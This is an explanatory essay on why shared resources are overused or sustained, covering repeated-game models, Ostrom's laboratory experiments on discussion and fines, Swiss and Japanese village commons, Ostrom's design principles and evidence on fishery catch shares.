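Hannesson (1997), in *Fishing as a Supergame*, makes the same comparison for a renewing fish stock and gets much less encouraging results. With a maximum growth rate of 20% and low fishing costs, restraint can hold among only two users at a discount factor of 0.9, three at 0.95 and fifteen at 0.99. A cheat in the token game takes a larger share of one round's return, whereas a cheat in Hannesson's fishery can in a single season take much of a stock that needed years to grow.

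In Hannesson's model, higher costs make restraint easier because a cheat runs out of profitable fish sooner. Raising the growth rate to 50% roughly doubles the number of users who can cooperate. Differences between users make cooperation harder. A fleet with lower costs than the rest has less to fear from a fishing war, since it can keep fishing after the others have to stop. Hannesson finds that a fairly small cost advantage can reduce the number of users who can cooperate to little more than two.

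### What weakens the threat

In the token game, a known last round removes the threat of punishment. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so everyone puts in 8 tokens. Behaviour in the second-to-last round then has no effect on what follows, so everyone puts in 8 tokens there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, whether there are ten rounds or a thousand. This does not happen if the players know the game will end but not when. In a fishery, a known end is a problem even for a sole owner. Hannesson notes that if the stock will be worth nothing afterwards, the owner does best to fish in the last season until another fish would not repay the cost of catching it.

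Hidden actions make the threat slower and less accurate. In the token game, a user can work out total use from his own return. If someone cheats by putting in 20.25 tokens, the return per token falls from 14 to about 10, so everyone knows that somebody cheated, but not who. In a real fishery, bad weather could cause the same fall. Users who treat every poor season as evidence of cheating will start fishing wars when nobody has cheated, but waiting for better evidence lets a cheat gain for longer. If discovery takes five rounds instead of one, the minimum discount factor for cooperation rises from 0.72 to about 0.94, because the condition becomes δ⁵ ≥ 0.72.

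*Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions* studies the case where users cannot see what others do. It reports that earlier work on the commons had mostly shown that credible future punishment can support cooperation.

Large numbers raise the threshold as well. For *n* users with enough tokens, it is

(*n* + 1)²/((*n* + 1)² + 4*n*).

| Users | Lowest discount factor that supports the optimum |
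|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.96 |

As the group grows, each user's share of the optimal rent shrinks towards zero, while the surplus from one round of cheating never falls below 81. A hundred patient users could still sustain the optimum in theory if they noticed every breach immediately, but such detection is hard to believe in a group of that size.

The theory's remaining weakness is that it allows too many outcomes. Eight patient users can sustain 36 tokens, but the same kind of threat also supports 40 or 50, and putting in 64 every round is an equilibrium however patient they are. The general result, called the folk theorem, is that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria of a repeated game if players are patient enough. The users cannot tell from the payoffs which equilibrium the others have in mind. The punishment is also hard to make credible,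 because once someone has cheated, all eight would gain by forgiving him immediately. If they foresee this, the threat deters nobody. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) studies strategies with memory in the fish war, including which equilibria survive when players can renegotiate.

Sorger finds that a standard model has infinitely many equilibria, even without memory, if the resource is productive enough. All of them end in overuse, but for any length of time, there is an equilibrium that keeps the stock close to its efficient level for at least that long. A century of careful use can therefore be part of an equilibrium that later leads to decline.

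Akao and Sorger (2012), in *On the sustainability of a common property resource*, go further and prove that almost any path of the stock, sustainable or ruinous, is an equilibrium of some game. The proof starts from a path and builds a game to fit it, with rewards that may depend on the stock as well as the catch, so it does not show that one particular fishery could follow every path. For erratic paths, the result also requires very impatient users. If the rule for the path can double the distance between two nearby stocks in one period, the theorem covers only discount factors up to 0.25.

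### When behaviour and the resource change each other

Users may not look ahead at all. In *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016), people, or bacteria, simply shift towards whichever behaviour pays better at the moment. Let *q* be the share of the population that holds back and *E* the condition of the resource, from 0 for depleted to 1 for full. The share *q* rises when restraint pays more than taking and falls when it pays less. The resource changes at the rate

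*E*(1 − *E*)(θ*q* − (1 − *q*)),

where θ measures how strongly those who hold back improve the resource, compared with how strongly the others degrade it. If θ is 2, the resource recovers whenever more than a third of the population holds back.

In their main case, they assume that taking brings a higher reward when the resource is full, and restraint brings a higher reward when it is depleted. When the resource is full, takers spread and run it down. Restraint then becomes the better choice and spreads, the resource recovers, and taking becomes the better choice again, so the commons cycles between depletion and recovery.

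Whether the cycles last depends on two ratios of incentives. The first is the advantage of taking from the full resource when others take, divided by that advantage when others hold back. The second is the advantage of restraint on the depleted resource when others take, divided by that advantage when others hold back. If the first ratio is larger, the swings grow, and the system spends longer and longer near each extreme before moving on. If the second is larger, the swings die out and the resource settles at an intermediate level. If the two are equal, the cycles repeat without growing or shrinking.

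In one of Weitz and colleagues' examples, the first ratio is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and the second is 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17, so the swings grow. If someone who holds back on a depleted commons while others take gained more than 0.75 by doing so, instead of 0.25, the second ratio would exceed 0.5 and the swings would die out. Subsidizing the first people to show restraint could therefore help more than rewarding those who join once restraint is common. Weitz and colleagues also find that the resource stays depleted if taking is always more profitable on a depleted commons, or if restraint is more profitable there only when others also hold back.

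The assumption that agents do better by showing restraint when a resource is depleted has to be justified in each case. It is plausible for bacteria that make a scarce nutrient, one of the paper's examples, and for fishing boats that lose money when fish are scarce. It is less obvious for a hungry herder when the grass is almost gone. The model also lets the resource recover from any condition short of complete ruin, whereas a real stock might die out at the low point of the first cycle.

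How fast behaviour and the resource respond doesn't affect which outcome occurs in this model. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* (Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay, 2020) analyses a broader class of models, where the environment may grow or decay by itself or have tipping points, and there speed does matter. It also mattered in Schaefer's fishery, where only boats that responded quickly produced swings. *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons* (2019) rebuilds the cycling model with separate individuals to study the effects of chance and of where they live.

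### The outcomes that theory allows

- Moderate overuse occurs when users look only at their own rewards and the present stock, and the resource renews fast enough, or becomes costly enough to harvest, to survive what they take.
- Collapse occurs when users keep taking more than the stock renews, which is most likely with many or impatient users, slow growth and cheap harvesting.
- Cycles occur when depletion makes restraint or exit pay and recovery makes taking pay again. They persist only if the incentives on the depleted resource are too weak to stop the swings.
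- Sustained restraint is possible when users are patient, expect to meet again with no known last round, can detect cheating soon enough to punish it, and expect one another to hold back.

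## Laboratory experiments with people

In theory, the fate of a commons depends partly on whether its users can talk and whether they can punish one another. Researchers can test this in a laboratory by paying people to use a shared resource and changing those conditions one at a time. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and the economists James Walker and Roy Gardner did so at Indiana University with the token game.

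### Playing without talk

Eight people sat at computer terminals and decided in each round how many tokens to put into the shared resource and how many to keep in the safe option. They could not communicate. After each round they learned the group's total but not what any individual had done.

Each token put to the safe use paid 5 cents. Theory predicted that the group would earn 39.5% of the maximum rent whether players had 10 tokens each or 25.

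*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reports that groups with 10 tokens per player earned 37% of the maximum on average, very close to the prediction. Groups with 25 tokens per player earned −3%, slightly less than if they had put every token in the safe use. Their returns were far below the prediction in the early rounds and began to approach it only later.

Even in the 10-token groups, individual players rarely put in the 8 tokens that the theory predicts. They put in more until the return fell sharply, cut back until it recovered, and then put in more again. Many later said their rule was to put in more if the last round's return was above 5 cents and less if it was below. Some put in all 10 tokens whenever the return was above 5 cents.

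This rule makes the total swing up and down. If all eight players put in 10 tokens, the return falls to 3 cents and they all cut back. Once the total is below 72, the return is above 5 cents and they all put in more. Like Gordon's newcomers, they look only at the average return, so the total can settle only at 72 tokens, where the rent is zero. Walker, Ostrom and Gardner (1989) tested Gordon's prediction, and the results from the 25-token groups came close to it.

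The rule may also explain why groups did worse with more tokens, which the equilibrium calculation cannot explain. A group with 10 tokens each has only 80 in total, so it cannot overshoot 72 by much. With 25 each, it has 200 and can overshoot far enough to lose heavily. Ostrom describes a 1997 test of this kind of explanation, in which Peter Deadman programmed artificial players with rules like those people had reported. The simulated groups swung up and down in the same way, and they earned close to the Nash prediction with 10 tokens each and close to nothing with 25.

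Jose Apesteguia reported in 2006 that results in games of this type depend little on whether players know the payoff formula. The formula predicts the 10-token total well, but probably not because people use it. A group total near the Nash equilibrium is therefore weak evidence that anyone reasoned their way to it.

Walker and Gardner also ran experiments in which heavy use could permanently destroy the resource. In *Rent Dissipation and Probabilistic Destruction of Common Pool Resources*, they report that whenever equilibrium play carried more than a negligible risk of destruction, the players destroyed the resource, usually quickly. Some groups had a second equilibrium that carried no risk and gave nearly the largest possible rent, but they did not settle on it. Even purely selfish players would have gained by moving to that equilibrium together, but they had no way to arrange the move.

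### Adding discussion

In another set of sessions, players completed ten rounds in silence and then heard that they could hold an open discussion before each remaining round. They left their terminals, sat facing one another and talked about what everyone should put in, then returned to them and chose in private. As before, they learned only the total, so they could tell that somebody had broken an agreement but not who.

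Groups with 10 tokens per player now earned close to 100% of the maximum rent. Players exceeded the agreed amount in 19 of 368 decisions, or about 5%. Groups with 25 tokens per player earned 62% on average, although results varied considerably between groups. Players in these groups broke their agreements 13% of the time.

Temptation could explain why the results differ between the two endowments. When everyone else keeps to the optimum, a player with 25 tokens can gain 62 by cheating, while a player with 10 can gain about 36. Larger endowments also let a single cheater do more damage to the others.

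Practice could explain some of the improvement, because the discussions always came after ten silent rounds, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. Silent groups with 25 tokens improved only towards the Nash prediction of 39.5%, while groups that talked averaged 62%. Silent groups with 10 tokens were already near the prediction, and it is not obvious how practice would have raised them from there to 100%.

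Players used the discussions to enforce agreements as well as to make them. When total investment was higher than agreed, they scolded the unknown culprit. One player complained that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon". In many cases, the scolding got the culprit to return to the promised amount.

If groups need to talk repeatedly to maintain an agreement, making talk expensive should weaken their cooperation. Ostrom and Walker tested this in *Communication in a Commons* by requiring players to pay to talk. This created a public-good problem, since everyone could join a discussion that only some had funded. In all three experiments, the difficulty of arranging discussions left groups less able to agree on a strategy or deal with cheats. But every group managed to pay for some discussion and used the resource significantly more efficiently as a result.

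Communication also increases cooperation in social dilemmas other than the token game, according to meta-analyses by David Sally in 1995 and Daniel Balliet in 2010, which pooled the results of many separate experiments.

### Adding fines

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are but words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this claim by letting some groups only talk, some only punish, and some talk once and then punish.

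All the experiments with fines gave each player 25 tokens, because cheating was more common with this larger endowment. Players first completed ten rounds in which they could see what each person had put in. After that, a player could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents, depending on the session, to fine someone else 10 to 80 cents.

People often paid the fee to fine others, and did so more when the fee was low and when each cent of it bought a larger fine. Selfish players would never pay it, because the punisher bears the whole fee while everyone benefits if the fined player cuts back. Punishing is therefore another public good. Most fines went to the heaviest users. A few fines seem to have been what Ostrom calls "blind revenge", in which people who had been fined struck back at light users they suspected of fining them.

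Fines alone raised the group's earnings modestly, to 39% of the maximum rent, which is almost exactly what theory predicts for selfish players who never fine anyone. The gain disappeared once Ostrom and her colleagues subtracted the fees and fines. Both payments leave the group, so a fine makes the group poorer unless it changes later behaviour enough to cover the cost.

Fines were far more effective when groups held a single discussion beforehand. These groups earned 85% of the maximum, or 69% after subtracting fees and fines. The discussion gave them an agreed amount to put in, so a fined player knew what the others expected of him. Without an agreement, a fined player learns that someone is angry with him but not how much he is supposed to put in.

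Finally, the researchers invited experienced players back and let six groups decide whether to have fines, how large to make them and how many tokens each person should put in. Four groups agreed to have fines and set the number of tokens. These groups earned 93% of the maximum, and their players broke the agreement only 4% of the time.

| Rule | Tokens per player | Share of maximum rent |
|---|---|---|
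| No talk and no fines | 10 | 37% |
| No talk and no fines | 25 | −3% |
| Discussion before every round | 10 | Nearly 100% |
| Discussion before every round | 25 | 62% |
| Fines set by the experimenters | 25 | 39% (no gain after fees and fines) |
| One discussion, then fines set by the experimenters | 25 | 85% (69% after fees and fines) |
| Fines chosen by the group | 25 | 93% |
| Group did not adopt an agreement | 25 | 56% |

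The last two rows don't isolate the effect of letting people choose their own rules, because the groups sorted themselves into those rows. The two groups that failed to reach an agreement, whose members then defected 42% of the time, may have contained more stubborn or distrustful people, who would have done badly under any rules. The players were also more experienced than those in the earlier sessions, and there were only six groups. The result does show that people can design a system of fines that works very well. Selfish players would not bother to do this, since working out rules takes effort and benefits everybody.

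Experiments on contributing to public goods give a similar ranking of talk and punishment. Bochet, Page and Putterman (2002), in *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*, found that communication raised contributions more than punishment did. After subtracting the cost of punishing, only communication significantly raised earnings. Punishment may do better over longer periods, since people who fear it eventually contribute enough that little of it is needed. Some experiments with more rounds have found a net benefit from punishment.

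### A resource that grows back

In a 2010 experiment published in *Science*, Marco Janssen, Robert Holahan, Allen Lee and Ostrom tested what would happen if the resource had to renew itself. Several players moved figures around the same computer screen in real time, collecting tokens scattered across it. New tokens appeared only if some remained, so a group that cleared the screen could earn nothing more.

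A player in this game has to decide quickly as well as selfishly, because if he leaves a token so that more tokens can grow, the next player to pass may take it. The token game lacks this race, which is familiar to fishers.

The researchers compared six sequences of rules, each made up of four-minute periods. They varied the order in which groups could talk, fine one another or do neither, so they could also see whether an effect lasted after they withdrew the rule that caused it.

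Communication raised the groups' joint results, and the benefit continued after the talking stopped, according to *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), a news release about the experiment. People again paid to punish one another, but unless the group could also talk, their fines did not increase the harvest, even before the cost of the fines was subtracted. This result is less favourable to punishment than that of the Indiana token game, where fines at least raised earnings before costs.

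The reason may be that the tokens in this game renew, so groups have to leave enough of them in the right places and wait. A fine can discourage a player from taking too much, but it doesn't establish when the group should start harvesting or how to divide up the screen. Players can agree on these things in a few sentences.

The magazine Reason calculated that communication alone raised harvests by 66% over the 530 tokens that groups collected when they could neither talk nor punish. That probably overstates the effect, because the magazine assumed that the lowest result without talk or punishment would have applied throughout.

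How much players can see of one another's actions also matters. In later experiments, groups with limited information about what others did found it harder to turn discussion into effective rules, and without discussion their performance declined faster. But before any discussion, players who could see more of what others were doing depleted the resource faster in the first round. Many people restrain themselves only as long as others do, and these players may have seen more clearly that others were taking from the resource.

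### Why cheap talk should not have worked

Economists call talk "cheap" when nothing enforces what people say. Like the herders' unenforced agreement, cheap talk doesn't change the payoffs. A selfish player with 10 tokens still earns the most by putting all 10 into the shared resource if the others keep their promises, or 8 if they put in 8 each. The others can work this out, so his promise should not affect what anyone does.

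Incompetence does not convincingly explain why people cooperate anyway. In laboratory auctions and competitive markets, people typically come close to the outcome predicted for selfish players within five rounds. They have more trouble finding the equilibrium of the token game, but the groups that talked settled near the outcome that was best for all of them rather than missing the equilibrium at random.

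The players met repeatedly, which can make restraint worthwhile even for selfish people, but the groups that could not talk also met repeatedly and still overused the resource. The sessions were also finite, so selfish players who knew which round was last and reasoned backwards from it should never have started cooperating. However, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that even selfish players may cooperate until near the end of a finite prisoner's dilemma if each thinks the other might be someone who returns cooperation. Talk could create such a belief, or help players settle on one of the many possible outcomes of a repeated game.

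Ostrom found that players responded to cheating by complaining and sometimes paying to impose fines, rather than by returning permanently to heavy use, as in the usual account. Repetition gave them opportunities to complain and repair the agreement, which may have been more useful than the threat of ending it.

The players may have cared about one another, but generosity alone cannot explain why they held back after the discussions, because generous people would have held back beforehand too. If everyone had cared a quarter as much about other players' earnings as about their own, the silent groups should have reached about 76% of the maximum rent, but they reached 37% or less.

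The model of Falk and colleagues fits the results better because it assumes that some players are reciprocal and hold back only if they expect others to do so. Discussion can create that expectation, and these players may also pay to fine a cheat if they are able to. This one assumption explains overuse when players cannot talk, restraint after they do, and costly punishment, which makes the model better than a theory with a separate explanation for each.

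People may also value keeping promises for its own sake. Players kept their word in about 95% of decisions in the 10-token groups, although nobody could have identified anyone who broke it. People who had cheated tended to stop after a scolding that carried no fine and did not name them. Ostrom concludes that the players had internalized a norm of keeping promises.

A sense of obligation and reciprocal preferences could easily work together. If most people feel bound by what they say, a promise gives a reciprocal player good evidence about what others will do. Discussion also helps people understand the game, judge whom they are dealing with and feel that they belong to a group, and neither explanation neatly covers these effects. The Indiana experiments allowed all of this at once, so they measure the combined effect of talking but not the contribution of each part.

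### Changing who receives what

A rule can directly change the private reward from using a shared resource, whereas talking and fines leave each player with what he takes. Jung (2025), in *Essays in Experimental and Health Economics*, tested partial output-sharing, which requires users to pool part of what they get from the resource. Higher levels of sharing reduced use.

Suppose the players in the token game share their payments from the resource. Each puts a fraction *s* of his payment into a pot that all eight divide equally, but still bears the full cost of each token he uses, which is the 5 it would have paid him in the safe use. Equilibrium use falls from 64 tokens without sharing to the optimum of 36 when *s* is 9/14, or about 64%. If the players shared everything, nobody would use the resource, because each would get back only an eighth of what his token added, which is at most 23/8,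 or about 2.9. A planner who knows only that more sharing reduces use could easily require too much of it.

In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) used a computer program to search for an allocation rule in a repeated trust game. Players receive money from a common pool and can keep it or return it with interest. The pool lasts only if they return enough.

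To illustrate the difficulty with made-up figures, suppose that a pool of 100 is divided equally among four people and that whatever they return grows by half. If three people return everything and one keeps his 25, the pool rises to 112.5. If two people keep theirs, it falls to 75. An allocator who always gives equal shares keeps giving to people who never return anything. But if the allocator gives each person a share in proportion to what he returned last time, someone who returned nothing receives nothing, so he has nothing with which to start cooperating again.

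Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate human players, which gave them a simulated economy for testing rules without human players. They then trained an allocator using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. When real people played under the resulting rule, they earned a larger surplus than under two baseline rules, one that supported everyone unconditionally and one that made support conditional on cooperation.

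Under the learned rule, the allocator adjusted its generosity to the resources available and temporarily gave less to people who had failed to return money. This punishment has an advantage over the Indiana fines, which destroyed money, because money withheld from one person can stay in the pool or go to somebody else.

The method depends on how well the simulated players resemble real ones, so the test with people matters. The method also requires an allocator who can decide what everyone receives. No one has that power on an open-access pasture or fishing ground, and a group that could create it would already have solved much of its problem. Koster and colleagues found a better rule for a manager to follow, whereas the Indiana groups had to manage themselves.

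### From the laboratory to a real commons

Laboratory experiments let researchers change a rule while keeping the resource and payoffs the same, which makes it easier to identify the rule's effect. If a village that holds regular meetings has a healthy forest, the meetings may have saved the forest, or the healthy forest may have given people a reason to meet. In the Indiana experiments, the researchers decided when discussion would begin, so the groups' success could not have caused it. This makes the evidence that discussion can cause restraint strong. The evidence for the effects of agreements is weaker because the groups chose whether to adopt them.

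Small stakes are a reason for caution about applying the results elsewhere. In the 10-token game, the gap between equilibrium and the optimum was worth about 25 cents per player in each round. A player can keep a promise without sacrificing much, but a fisher with a loan to repay may lose his boat by keeping one. The problem may already appear in the experiments, since agreements broke down more often when players had 25 tokens and could gain more by cheating.

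The players also had little history together and no further dealings after the session. Most such experiments last an hour or two and use university students in the United States or western Europe. A student who cheats can go home and never see the others again, which may make cheating easier than it is in a village. But students also arrive without old quarrels, debts or differences of rank, which may make agreement easier. It isn't clear in advance which effect is larger.

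Researchers have recruited other players to test whether the results hold beyond American undergraduates. Ahn, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *A common-pool resource experiment with postgraduate subjects from 41 countries*, ran nine sessions between 1998 and 2007 to test whether the effect of face-to-face discussion held among graduate students and professionals from many disciplines. Juan-Camilo Cardenas replicated the main Indiana findings with villagers in remote parts of Colombia who knew one another and depended on real shared resources, so the findings are not limited to American undergraduates.

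Enforcement in the laboratory is unusually easy. The computer reports the total accurately, and in the sessions with fines it also shows what each person did. Nobody can refuse to pay a fine or take revenge outside the room. A village has to pay a guard to watch the forest, decide whether the guard is honest, and deal with offenders who are armed or well connected. Ostrom points out that users outside the laboratory also have to discover how their resource behaves, while experimenters can explain it to their subjects.

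The wording of the instructions can affect whether people's behavior in a game reflects their behavior in a particular place. In work presented at a conference of the International Association for the Study of the Commons, IASC (2025), researchers tried to make a commons game reproduce differences they had observed between communities in the field. Describing the game in a realistic context helped. Letting players punish one another did not help by itself, but combined with the realistic description, it revealed differences in how communities used punishment and whether they sustained cooperation. Players apparently brought their local habits into the game only when they recognized the situation, so an abstract game may miss the customs that a working commons depends on.

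## Observation of working commons, from villages to software bots

The village of Törbel, in the Swiss canton of Valais, has grazed its cattle on shared mountain pastures for more than five hundred years, and the land is still productive. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) uses the anthropologist Robert Netting's research there as its first case study. Because no experimenter chose Törbel's rules, their effects are harder to identify than they would be in a laboratory.

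### Törbel's rule on cows

Törbel's 600 or so villagers own their fields, gardens and hay meadows privately. In summer, a small group of herdsmen looks after everyone's cows on the alp, the high meadows that the village owns in common, and makes cheese from the milk. A regulation of 1517 bars citizens from sending more cows to the alp than they can feed over the winter. Netting reported in 1976 that the village still enforced it.

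The limit works because winter feed is scarce and comes from private land. A farmer may send up only as many animals as his own hay would feed through the winter, so he can't buy extra animals in spring, fatten them on the village's grass and sell them in autumn. The village also doesn't need to renegotiate each family's quota every year. But the rule doesn't guarantee that the valley's hay will feed only as many cows as the alp can. If farmers learned to grow much more hay, the same rule would permit overgrazing.

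In Törbel, a local official fined anyone who exceeded their quota and kept half of the money, whereas players in the Indiana experiments had to pay to punish a cheat.

Cheating was also hard to hide. The villagers counted the cows as soon as they went up, because each family's share of the cheese depended on how many it had sent. A farmer with an extra cow would have had to declare it and risk a fine, or leave it out of the count and lose its share of the cheese. When cheating is this easy to detect, a modest fine can deter it. A fine of just over 0.7 would deter one of the ten herders if he were certain to be caught, but it would have to exceed 7 if his chance of being caught were only one in ten.

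Other rules limited the number of users and made them share the work. Buying land in Törbel did not give a stranger any right to the alp. Cattle owners meet every year to elect officials and discuss policy, and they usually owe work or fees in proportion to the number of animals they send. They repair paths, rebuild corrals after avalanches and spread manure on the pasture.

The cattle rules may not fully explain why Törbel's land wasn't overused. Late marriage, celibacy and emigration also limited the pressure on it until the village's population grew in the nineteenth century. Japanese villages that Margaret McKean studied controlled the number of users more directly. They gave rights in the common forests and meadows to households, and a household couldn't split in two without the village's permission. A large family therefore got no more from the commons than a small one. This removed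 the kind of incentive that led heirs in the Sri Lankan fishery to build more nets.

Many of the Japanese villages hired "detectives" who patrolled on horseback. As pay, a detective could demand cash and sake from a minor offender he caught. The village could also confiscate the offender's harvest, and it held his horse and tools until he paid a fine.

### What the critics of Hardin objected to

Törbel's alp, with its members, quotas and fines, is the kind of governed commons that Hardin's critics accused him of confusing with open access. The difference mattered for policy because people who thought shared land was bound to fail recommended dividing it up or handing it to the state. Ostrom quotes Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, who wrote in a 1979 book that private ownership of farmland or pasture solves the problem "at one stroke".

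The Swiss and Japanese villagers owned their fields privately for centuries and could have divided the mountain land too, but they chose to keep it in common. Netting thought that common ownership suits land that produces little per acre, has unreliable yields, is hard to improve, and has to be used over a large area or developed by a large group. A family with its own strip of high pasture could lose everything in a bad summer, whereas a share in the whole alp spreads the risk. Fencing hundreds of strips would also be expensive for land that grows so little grass.

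Swiss farmers still hold about four-fifths of the alpine territory in some form of common property, and researchers have rarely reported overuse. Where it has occurred, either the limits were too loose or several villages shared an alp without rules that bound them all. Even when each village is well governed, the alp they share can therefore be close to open access.

Hardin later said he should have written of the "unmanaged" commons, which only partly answers his critics. His reasoning still holds for a pasture with no limits on use, but it no longer predicts that a shared pasture will fail. That depends on whether the users manage it, and his arithmetic doesn't explain when they will. Ostrom (1999) acknowledged that some commons dilemmas have continued unabated, although local users in all parts of the world have created their own rules.

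### The design principles

Ostrom compared Törbel and the Japanese villages with long-lived irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. She found no single set of rules common to them all. In Alicante, where a dam has stored water since 1594, farmers buy hours of water at a Sunday auction. In Valencia, which has no such storage, each farmer takes as much as he can use when his turn comes. Ostrom therefore looked for more general features that the systems shared, and in 1990 she proposed eight "design principles".

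Ostrom drew her list from successful cases, so it could not show on its own that failed commons lacked these features. She also examined some failures, including the Sri Lankan fishery, and described the list as speculative. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) tested it more broadly in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*. They collected 91 studies published after Ostrom's book and coded 77 cases from them. For each case, they recorded whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term or had clearly failed. They split three of the principles in two, which gives the eleven conditions in this table.

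| Condition | Successes among cases with it | Successes among cases without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1b. The resource has clear boundaries | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2a. The rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2b. Users benefit in proportion to what they contribute | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
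| 4a. Monitors check on use and on the resource | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4b. The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Penalties depend on how serious the offence is | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. The government lets users make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Small organizations fit within larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

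Every condition was more common among the successes, and the gap was especially wide for monitors who answer to the users. One of the studies compared two forests in Nepal that both had guards. In the first, local households paid and supervised the guards. In the second, the local authorities paid them and the users did not supervise them, and by the end of the study people had begun to take too much timber.

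The last two principles are less useful for telling success from failure. Of the 20 failed cases with information on each principle, 13 had a government that let users make their own rules, and 13 had nested organizations. The association between nested organizations and success was also weak enough that chance could plausibly explain it.

### Why people watch one another

In the villages Ostrom studied, a first offence usually brought a small penalty, and the other villagers kept obeying the rules. In the standard theory of repeated games, they would have punished the cheating by returning to heavy use of the commons. She argues that a small penalty is enough for someone who normally complies but had a bad year, because it reminds him of the rule and shows everyone else that cheats get caught. A heavy fine could leave him resentful and less willing to comply.

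This works if people are willing to restrain themselves as long as most others do. They need to know how many others are complying, which gives each of them a selfish reason to keep watch. A user who checks on his neighbours and finds no cheating still learns that he isn't being exploited. Monitoring therefore benefits the person who does it, whereas economic theory had treated it as purely a public good.

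Some rules let users monitor each other with very little extra effort. When farmers take turns drawing water from a canal, the next in line waits nearby for the current user to finish. The farmer whose turn is ending would like a few more minutes, and the one waiting would like to start early, so each stops the other from cheating without having to make a special trip to check.

Critics of the principles have mostly objected that they are too rigid or leave too much out. Herding groups in the African Sahel negotiate access to overlapping pastures as conditions change, so a fixed boundary would not suit them. In western Zimbabwe, Frances Cleaver found villagers who would rather spend time reaching a consensus about water than impose penalties. Other researchers have found that connections to outside markets weaken local cooperation. In Papua New Guinea, for instance, communities near markets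 were more likely to have overfished the more valuable species on their reefs.

Cox and colleagues accept that the list is incomplete, and recommend treating the principles as factors that make success more likely but don't guarantee it. They also leave open whether principles drawn from small communities apply to very large resources. The users of an ocean can't watch one another the way herders on a single alp can count one another's cows.

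### What the published cases leave out

Published cases probably make shared resources look more durable than they were, because a commons that failed in 1600 may have left no village archive and no descendants for an anthropologist to interview. Ostrom's colleagues had a bibliography of nearly 5,000 items but selected only cases with extended fieldwork and information about the resource, its users, the rules and the results. McKean wrote that she had yet to find a Japanese commons that suffered ecological destruction "while it was still a commons". Her evidence is striking, but it leaves out any land that villagers divided or sold because sharing it was going badly.

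Overlooking failed commons does not automatically make a useless rule look useful. Suppose that half of all commons fail, whether or not they have guards. If researchers find every survivor but only one failure in five, they will see five survivors for every failure in both groups. They will overestimate how often commons survive but correctly find that guards make no difference.

The comparison is biased if a commons' chance of being recorded depends on its rules as well as its outcome. Researchers can easily overlook a commons that works through habit and family ties, with no written rules. If such cases are missing, the right-hand column of the table contains too few successes, and formal rules look more necessary than they are. Cox and colleagues also had to leave a condition blank when a case description didn't mention it, and for some conditions they had information on fewer than half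 of the 77 cases.

Researchers who believed in the principles might also have looked harder for them in successful villages. The review offers some evidence against this, because studies that never mentioned the principles supported them about as strongly as studies that set out to test them. But Cox and colleagues coded success according to each study author's judgement, so their results can't be more reliable than those judgements.

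The larger problem is that communities choose their rules, often in response to the state of the resource. One statistical study found better forests in Indian villages that hired guards for more months of the year. Another, covering 95 community-managed forests in India, found worse forests where there were guards. The researchers concluded that villagers were more likely to hire guards when their forest was already in poor condition. If so, the guards may have been helping even though the correlation was negative. A positive correlation can mislead too, since a village whose members get on well may find it easier both to protect its forest and to pay a guard.

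### Catch shares in fisheries

Commercial fisheries provide many more cases, with yearly catch records. When a government limits only the fleet's total catch, each crew has a reason to race for fish before others take them. Under catch shares, the government gives each fisher, cooperative or community a fixed percentage of the total, and holders can often sell their shares.

A fisher with a secure 2% of the catch has less reason to race others for fish. He also has more reason to support a sensible limit on the total catch, because the limit that makes the whole fishery most valuable tends to make his share most valuable too. But he can still gain by cheating, as with any quota, so somebody has to enforce the limit.

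*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) examined 11,135 commercial fisheries between 1950 and 2003, of which 121 had adopted catch shares by 2003. It classed a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was less than 10% of its highest recorded catch up to then. About 27% of the world's fisheries were collapsed in 2003. Fisheries with catch shares were about half as likely to be collapsed as the others.

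Governments had introduced catch shares disproportionately in a few places, such as Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia, where the fish might have fared better anyway. Costello, Gaines and Lynham therefore matched catch-share fisheries with others in the same ecosystem or with the same kind of fish. They also compared fisheries before and after they adopted catch shares.

In the matched comparisons, catch shares lowered the chance of collapse by about 7 percentage points, plus roughly another half point for each year they were in place. The yearly effect is about enough to cancel the trend in other fisheries, where the proportion that had collapsed was rising by 0.54 points a year. If every fishery had adopted catch shares in 1970 and the effect had been the same everywhere, only 9% would have been collapsed in 2003.

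That last figure requires a large assumption, because a government that can estimate a fish stock, set a limit and police hundreds of boats may succeed with catch shares where another would fail. Matching fisheries by ecosystem or species doesn't make their governments equally capable. Comparing a fishery with its own past accounts for lasting differences between governments, but the government may have cut the total catch or hired more inspectors when it introduced catch shares. Catch shares also come with a scientific limit on the total catch, so part of the benefit may come from the limit rather than from how fishers divide it.

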